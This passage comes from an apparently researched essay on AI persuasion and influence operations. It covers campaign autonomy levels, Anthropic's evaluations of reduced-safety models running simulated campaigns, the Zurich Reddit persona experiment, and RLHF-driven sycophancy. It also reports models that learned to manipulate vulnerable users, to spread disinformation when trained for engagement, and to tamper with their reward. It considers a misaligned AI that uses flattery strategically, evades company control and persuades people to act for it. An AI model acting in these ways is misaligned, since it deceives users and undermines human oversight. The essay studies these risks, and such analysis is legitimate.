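Their data are more limited. They cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted people's firmly held beliefs, and note that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Their most detailed figures on a real operation predate generative AI and concern the fake American accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

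Schroeder and colleagues say this illustrates how slow and expensive human operators are, which AI could change. But if so much of the material went to so few people, the operation may have lacked a wider audience rather than staff, and writing faster might only have sent more posts to the same 1%.

A later paper with the same first author is more definite about the present. According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, there was still no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They arrange AI-assisted campaigns on a ladder:

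1. People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
2. People direct a set of AI personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to the audience, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work among themselves.

They consider the top level speculative and expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first, because local people supply judgement, credibility and access to established accounts. The influence scenario goes beyond even the fourth level, because no human would have chosen the campaign's purpose.

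### Campaigns that people ran with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 personas on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

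Anthropic says the operator wanted long-term engagement, not viral hits. A patient AI would presumably want the same, so the lack of a viral post doesn't prove that the campaign failed. But an account can "engage" with a stranger just by replying to a post that the stranger never looks at again, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many people wrote back, came to trust a persona or changed their minds.

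Newer cases are bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and grades their reach on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, where content stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six, which has the widest impact.

| Operation | What it ran | Category | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
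| French advertising agency, aimed at audiences on six continents | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Little observable engagement with 8,913 articles |
| Turkish technology company, aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Two | No evidence of spread into real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh | Automated fake news for video channels | Three | Videos on several channels, no evidence of a wider audience |
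| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a radio station | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |

As far as Anthropic could tell, the operation with a thousand accounts reached fewer people than the one with a radio station, which already had listeners. This fits the setting Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe, in which only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news across 38 African countries surveyed.

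The French case shows how easily AI lets one operator address separate communities. The operator published in about 20 languages and rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, under the names of journalists who didn't exist. The sites looked independent, but their shared infrastructure was a common weak point, and investigators traced roughly 70 of them to a single operator.

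These cases probably understate what such campaigns could do. Anthropic sees only operations that use Claude and that it catches, so one that avoided notice for two years wouldn't be in the table. It also stopped the French operation before it had time to build an audience.

### Running a campaign without a human

In all four of those operations, people chose the targets and the message. Anthropic also tests how much of a campaign its models could run alone, using versions with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms. The two test scenarios involve discouraging voters and inflaming divisions between groups.

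The results changed quickly during 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 5 on an updated version and judged it to be "well below" what an autonomous operation requires. On that version, Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 out of 32 in the voter scenario and 26 in the other, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5. Anthropic associates scores in the higher range with a model that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight.

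Anthropic nevertheless calls the result inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum, so the test can no longer separate models near the threshold. Opus 5 was only 2.5 points behind in the second scenario, a small gap between a model "well below" the threshold and one within range. More seriously, Claude also played the people the campaign was trying to influence. Success with them shows that the model can plan, post and recover from simulated account bans for weeks, but not that a human would trust it. The normally trained version of the model refused both tasks.

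### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used fake personas to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million. Members of the community post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The people the AI argued with didn't know they were in an experiment.

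The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), divides the posts into three groups. In the first, the AI received only the post. In the second, it also received another model's guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's posting history. In the third, a model trained on successful past comments wrote the reply.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
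|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The AI did far better than the average member. The AI that saw only the post had a higher success rate than about 96% of even those members who already had many deltas. Personal details added almost nothing. The success rates with and without them differed by about one percentage point, and either could plausibly be several points higher or lower.

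This estimate may be too high. The AI produced 16 drafts of each reply and another model picked the best, while most people write one. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that later disappeared. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is a cruder measure but still more than double the human rate. A delta shows only that someone said their mind had changed that day, in a place where people go to have their minds changed. Nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted, as controlled persuasion experiments can.

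The researchers report that no member ever said they suspected AI had written the comments. This supports the part of the scenario in which personas pass as people. The study didn't test what happens when several fake members agree with each other, so it isn't evidence about swarms. A researcher also read every comment before it was posted, so humans supervised the whole campaign.

The experiment had serious ethical failings. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody in the community had consented, and its rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made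 the study unworkable.

The false identities raise an ethical problem, and they may also make the comments more persuasive. Someone who says "this happened to me" is offering testimony that readers often can't check. The experiment can't show how much the invented lives helped to persuade readers, because its three groups don't separate comments that used them from comments that didn't.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to prevent publication, calling the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's representative calling the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.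 If they don't, they will be slower to believe both new AI personas and honest newcomers.

### A million accounts and no crowd

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was supposed to be for AI agents only, with humans as spectators. Within days it displayed a count of about 1.5 million registered agents, and some of their posts about consciousness and secret languages alarmed people elsewhere. Then researchers at the security company Wiz got a look at its database. About 17,000 people owned the agents, which comes to

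1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88

agents per owner. The site also had no reliable way to tell an AI agent from a person posting as one.

The count is therefore weak evidence of independent action, because an agent may post on its owner's instructions and a dramatic post may be a human's joke. It also doesn't measure an audience, since an account can exist without anyone reading it. The view counts in the Malaysian operation are poor evidence of an audience too. The seller's control panels recorded millions of views for one official, but the software was there to generate fake views, and one request was for a million of them.

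OpenAI's agents came closer to acting independently, since nobody told them to post on the German wiki, but their posts were meant for other agents looking for answers to a test. Nobody has yet documented an AI that created many personas on its own initiative to win over the public.

A claim about an AI swarm is easier to judge if we know how many separate operators are behind it, who chose its aim, and how many humans replied and then came back. We can't learn any of this from the number of accounts.

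### What platforms remove

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, occasionally buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the team identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered likes, comments, shares and views to its non-political posts in late 2025. Five weeks after the purchases, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024.

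| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still up after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

The 50.4% is a simple average of the seven platforms, whose figures vary greatly. The right-hand column may be more important, because the impression of popularity that an account helped to create can outlast the account. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

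For a persona that needs time to make friends, even moderate removal rates add up. If a share s of accounts survives each five-week period, the share that survives six months (26 weeks) is

s^(26/5)

At the average rate, s is 0.496 and only about 3% of accounts would last. Roughly one in 7,000 would last on X, and about 81% on TikTok. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that a careful persona runs the same risk as a cheap commercial bot. The second assumption is doubtful, because a bot that likes hundreds of unrelated posts is much easier to spot than an account that chats to a few people.

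Platforms remove much more fake activity when someone points it out to them. Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates around five elections in 2024 and 2025, and TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the organization reported them. The Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tracked about 300 accounts in one Russian operation in 2025. X removed 73% of the posts the institute detected, and TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90%. TikTok's poor result in the NATO test is therefore probably due more to what it looks for unprompted than to what it can remove.

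Platforms also have mixed motives. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, but a site would lose that money if it had so many fakes that people left. The researchers therefore expect platforms to keep manipulation at a tolerable level without eliminating it. They want regulators to require continuous monitoring and outside audits that check for coordination between accounts, not whether posts are true.

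### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to ask account holders for proof that they are human. An ordinary identity check links an account to a name and a document. Proof of personhood is narrower and aims to show that a real human is behind an account, ideally with only one account per human, without revealing who that human is.

Either could drastically shrink a swarm. An AI with a thousand personas would need a thousand people's credentials, and in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models failed completely at a simulated bank-style identity check. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof of personhood would not fully solve the problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric checks, such as face or eye scans, create privacy risks, and stolen biometric data is harder to replace than a stolen password. Thieves can also take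 over accounts that have already passed the checks.

Real-name rules can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who often depend on anonymity for their safety. Such rules still have political support. In early 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for an end to widespread online anonymity, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 03/03/2026* (2026). Schroeder and colleagues prefer systems that verify people but let them post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch stolen accounts. These systems protect privacy only if the organisation that verifies people can't later link them to their posts.

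Even a perfect check would show only that a person holds the account, not that the person wrote or believes what it posts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe campaigns in which real people with established accounts choose AI-written messages and pass them on. An AI that had won a few thousand loyal supporters wouldn't need fake personas, because those supporters could post on its behalf.

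### Which limits weaken as AI improves

The labour cost of running fake personas has already fallen. A person can keep track of only a limited number of them, while an AI can look up what each one said last month. Unfamiliarity with local language and culture is also less of a barrier than it used to be, although Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that models still perform unevenly in many African languages. The software that platforms use to detect fake accounts has the same weakness, so speakers of these languages aren't necessarily safer.

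Detecting fake accounts by their similar behavior will probably become less reliable, since an AI can make each of a thousand personas sound like a different person. Video calls are also much weaker proof of identity than they used to be. Checks that don't depend on how convincing somebody seems should remain more reliable. For example, a finance department can phone the supposed sender of a message on a number it already has, and an office can ask people to come in person.

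AI companies can currently block influence campaigns that use their models. Anthropic could stop the campaigns described above because the operators were sending it their instructions. A misaligned AI running its own weights on its own machines would not depend on an AI company in this way, so the platforms would have to find it from the outside, with help from whoever hosted its computers.

The most lasting limit on the influence of fake personas may be audience demand. On this argument, disinformation has never been scarce. People who want false stories that flatter their side can already find more than they could ever read, so new stories mostly compete with existing ones.

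Platform data from before generative AI give this some support. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 networks of fake accounts that Meta had identified. They reached at least 37 million Facebook users, but three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, largely because ordinary users reshared their posts. One group in Kosovo had a hijacked comedy page and just six fake user accounts, but people with no connection to it reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times.

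Among users who saw any of this material in the weeks before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. If AI multiplied it by ten and all else stayed the same, the share would be only about 3%. These users were also more likely than others to be seeing content from untrustworthy sources already. Appel and colleagues could study only the networks that Meta caught, and they measured what people saw but not how it affected them.

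One weakness of the argument from demand is that fake websites may matter even if no human visits them, because AI companies collect text from the web to train their models. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda, whose hundreds of sites have few human readers and seem designed to get into training data. People could then hear the network's claims from a chatbot they trust.

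The argument's other weakness is that it is about posts, which people can scroll past. Demand for more political articles may be near its limit, but demand for someone who answers at three in the morning and remembers how the job interview went probably isn't. A persona that offered this wouldn't have to compete for space in people's feeds, because they would seek it out.

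## Flattery and engagement-seeking

A persona that people seek out has to be pleasant to talk to, and an easy way to be pleasant is to agree. Chatbots already tend to do this, even without anyone planning it, because developers train models partly on people's opinions of their answers, and people tend to like answers that take their side.

### How approval becomes a reward

Once a model can write fluently, developers usually refine its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers as raters would. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score higher.

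Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which links scores to choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Rearranging it gives the gap in reward that a pattern of choices implies:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The flattering answer's reward advantage is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If raters didn't care about flattery, they would split evenly and the advantage would be zero.

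Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which a number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With an advantage of 0.41, their result comes to

odds of flattery after training = odds before × 1.5^β

A model that starts out flattering people half the time would do so 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. But a model that starts out flattering people in one answer out of a thousand would still do so less than 1% of the time at β = 5, because this kind of training mostly strengthens what a model already does.

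Raters' preference for accurate answers counteracts the incentive to flatter, provided they can recognise accuracy. If they pick a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, correctness gives an advantage of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and flattery worth 0.41 can't make up for an error. When raters can't tell which answer is right, flattery may determine which one they pick.

Raters might favour agreement because it can seem kinder, even when they think the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, flattery should be worst when the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but chatbot users do grade answers to their own questions when they press the thumbs-up button.

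The researchers also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Selecting replies by reward score can therefore increase sycophancy, but these reward models favoured the correction on most questions.

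In principle, developers could fix this simply by penalising a model whenever it endorses a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage exactly. But developers would need a program that recognises flattery reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors, which could leave a model that flatters in ways the detector misses.

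### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

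OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

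This fits the theory well, although OpenAI calls it an early assessment and hasn't shown what the same update would have done without the thumbs data. The company also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effects worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the sycophantic update. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. Users' approval won't reveal this problem, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

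The episode is mildly reassuring about crude flattery, because OpenAI noticed it and began to reverse it within days. But a model that flattered people only slightly more than its predecessor might have stayed in use.

### What agreement does to people

The best-known study of flattery's effects is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), published in *Science* after a 2025 preprint. The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. In response to ordinary requests for advice, the models approved in about 87% of cases, compared with 39% for human replies. In response to statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or illegal, the models approved 47% of the time.

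The third set came from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

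The 51% rate is what a coin toss would produce, so it may partly reflect poor judgement rather than flattery. For the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often as humans on ordinary advice.

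Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

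The experiment compares a flattering chatbot with a critical one. It has no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it can't separate the effect of the flattery from that of the criticism. The 13% gap also looks modest for such a comparison, since participants were nearly as willing to return to a chatbot that had told them they were morally wrong. And it measures what people said they would do after one conversation, whereas the influence scenario needs them to come back for months.

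In another experiment, the researchers showed all participants AI-written replies but told some that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the replies more and were more willing to return, but flattery changed their judgement of the quarrel no more than it did for participants who knew the replies came from an AI. A warm, friendly tone made no difference to flattery's effect on judgement either. An AI may therefore gain trust by posing as human, but it can distort how people see their own behaviour even when they know it is an AI.

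Flattery of this sort is seriously limited as a tool of influence because it reinforces the views people already hold. A chatbot that agrees with everyone makes angry people angrier and confident people more certain, but it can't bring them all round to a single cause. It can gain their trust, but an AI with an aim of its own would at some point have to draw on that trust by telling people something they didn't want to hear.

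### Training for sales, votes and attention

Developers might reward models for user feedback as well as for approval from raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about this, using models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, so tests on average users would miss the manipulation.

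*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that an audience would choose over a competitor's. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories, and were told to stay truthful. Another model played an audience of 20 different characters and chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's stated reasons. They then had GPT-4o check the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

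The table gives the results for the version that included the audience's reasons. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time against its untrained self.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
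| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most quoted result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. This result is for Qwen on social media, where the rise in disinformation amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model invented a silicone casing for a watch cover, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story had said at least 78. For sales and elections, the paper's table is a better guide than its summary, which pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

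Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models. But winning and lying are less closely linked than the title suggests. Qwen became less honest about products while gaining almost no sales, and Llama gained engagement on social media while spreading less disinformation.

The audience was also artificial. In the one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which suggests that the persuasive gains carry over to humans. El and Zou's results are still relevant to the influence scenario because a reward for winning people over made most of the models somewhat less truthful, even though nobody asked them to deceive and they had no long-term plans.

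### Measurements from 2026

Developers now test for sycophancy, and some models have probably improved. Anthropic sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy. In the results Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Real conversations are more informative than invented test questions, though Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Relationships and spirituality are also the topics that matter most to somebody who treats a chatbot as a confidant.

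Comparisons between companies are less reliable. In an April 2026 comparison on Wizwand, a website that lists benchmark results, sycophancy rates range from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 is at 53% and the older GPT-4o at 34%, which would suggest that OpenAI's models had become more sycophantic. But on another of the site's lists, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, GPT-4o does worse than the main version of GPT-5, scoring 14.5 against about 5. A small test from June 2026, with eight prompts and a Gemini model as the judge, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first of 16 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

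The tests disagree because they measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, found that one benchmark ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another ranks it as the least. One benchmark tests whether a model abandons a correct fact when the user objects, and the other tests whether it validates people who ask for advice. On the advice benchmark, GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic even though OpenAI had trained it to be less so.

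Of the 70 papers in the review, 44 cover models that give in to a user's factual or logical error. Only five cover models that put the user's comfort first by being warm or avoiding unwelcome feedback, and only one covers models that quietly lower their standards to suit the user. An AI companion could do both for months without saying anything false. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they were divided on whether these subtler habits count as sycophancy. Better scores on the easier tests, which check whether a model gives in to an error, are therefore weak evidence that it avoids the kind of flattery that would best sustain a friendship.

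### A habit or a means to an end

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts human flatterers, who usually want something, with AI, whose sycophancy it attributes to training data, training targets and design. People adjust their flattery to whoever holds power, and they steer conversations towards subjects that invite a compliment. Chatbots flatter everyone on every topic, and mostly wait for the user to express an opinion first.

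There is strong evidence that flattery is a by-product of training. Researchers have found a preference for flattery in raters' choices and in reward models, and have found that sycophancy rises when they select for higher scores. OpenAI's account of the events of April 2025 describes the same process in a product.

There is very little evidence of AI models using flattery as a means to some further aim. Ye and colleagues point out that most studies can't observe intent at all. The closest evidence they describe is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple conversations went on to use more strategic ways of raising their reward. Standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. The experiment suggests that flattery can be a first step towards worse behaviour, but the models were still seeking reward, not power or protection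 from shutdown.

Du and colleagues' contrast suggests a way to distinguish flattery aimed at gaining influence from a plain habit of agreeing. Researchers could show a model the same weak business plan from two users, one of whom decides whether the model stays in service. A model that only has a habit of agreeing should praise both equally. Extra praise for the powerful user would be a warning sign but not proof, because the model could have learned to flatter bosses from the many examples in human writing.

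Researchers might learn more from cases where a model disagrees with its users. A sycophantic model should be just as encouraging when a user plans to delete the app and spend more time with friends. If a model agreed with its users about everything except leaving, sycophancy would not explain its behaviour. However, a developer that rewards time spent in the app could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would also need to know how the company trained the model.

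At first, it might not matter much whether a misaligned AI flattered people as a strategy or because training had made it agreeable. If training had already made it agreeable, it would have people's trust without having schemed for it, and could start using that trust once it had a reason to.

### Personas that users spread

In some reports, users seem to work for a chatbot persona. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people, mostly GPT-4o users, who announced on Reddit that their AI had "awakened". Many began posting long texts that the AI had written, signed by both the user and the AI. The texts were often about spirals, recursion and the AI's self-awareness, so Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

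Some users went further and published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer records that let a particular persona continue on another company's model. Others founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights, including the return of GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it. In *Parasitic AI*, CivAI's 2026 version of the article, Lopez estimates that such projects appeared in about 30% of cases.

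This resembles several steps of the influence scenario. A user becomes devoted to a persona, then gives it an audience and helps it survive a change of model. In one exchange, two personas had their users pass coded messages that the users probably couldn't read. The messages included a posting schedule and roles for recruits. But the humans opened the accounts and did all the copying and pasting, and Lopez found most of the personas' grander plans silly.

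The observations are interesting, but the method is weak. Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand for the pattern and had no comparison group. The 30% figure describes people who were already posting publicly about their personas, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general. Lopez also found few complete conversations, and without them an outsider can't tell whether the chatbot or the user proposed a project.

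The timing gives some support to the idea that the model itself mattered. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. The rise came before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so Lopez suspects one from 27 March. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting this material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August, though some would presumably have stopped anyway.

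The shared focus on spirals could have arisen without deliberate coordination. Copies of one model behave alike in similar conversations, and Lopez could get GPT-4o to produce the same themes with little prompting. Seeds passed from user to user would spread the vocabulary further. Lopez considers deliberate takeover attempts possible but thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan, as parasites evolve without intending harm.

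One commenter on the original article objected that the comparison with parasites leaves out what the users believe. The commenter argued that people who think they have met a conscious being in distress post on its behalf out of misguided kindness, which is no more mysterious than a Christian handing out Bibles. Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity explain much of this behavior, but added that the personas also inflate their users' sense of importance. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts.

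Ordinary sycophancy explains much of this. If a user hopes that the AI is conscious, the chatbot says it is, and each excited reply from the user invites a more dramatic answer. CivAI quotes a user who confronted ChatGPT after six months and got the reply, "We were trying to please you." That confession isn't conclusive because, as Lopez notes, a sycophantic chatbot would also confess to a user who had stopped believing.

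Complete conversations from a random sample of users would be much better evidence. They would show how often personas of this kind appear without the user asking for one, and whether the user or the AI first suggests telling the world.

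## How far AI persuasion changes opinions and actions

People who post on behalf of a chatbot persona are already devoted to it. To gain power or protection, the AI in the influence scenario would also have to change the minds of people who are indifferent or opposed, and get some of them to act. Researchers have tested this part of the scenario in large controlled experiments.

### What the experiments measure

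Most persuasion studies measure stated opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot and then rate it again. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see whether the new opinion has lasted. A few measure actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving away money.

People's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as having thought about the subject twice. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something else. The effect is the difference between the groups:

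effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group

If the averages are 62 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is 12 percentage points, which could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. On a yes-or-no question, a 12-point effect means that 12 more people in every hundred said yes, so points aren't always comparable between studies.

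### AI against expert persuaders

Until 2026, AI seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two directly and found almost no difference. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots changed opinions about as much as real campaign advertisements did.

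Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, got a different result with newer models and much stronger human opponents. In three of their four experiments, participants spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with a persuader who argued for one of ten British policies. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on real participants.

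| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

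For the coaching, 43 debaters came back to study the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say rather than from special insight into people. The set-up also favoured it somewhat, because the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied.

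In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Import AI (2026) quotes the June version of the paper as calling AI "nearly 3x more effective", and the revised version says more than three times. The ratio is less certain than either phrase suggests, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more certain. But the donors were giving away less than a pound that they had only just received, and the canvassers might have done better in person.

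### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, suggested why AI might win. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a written message from the same model. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

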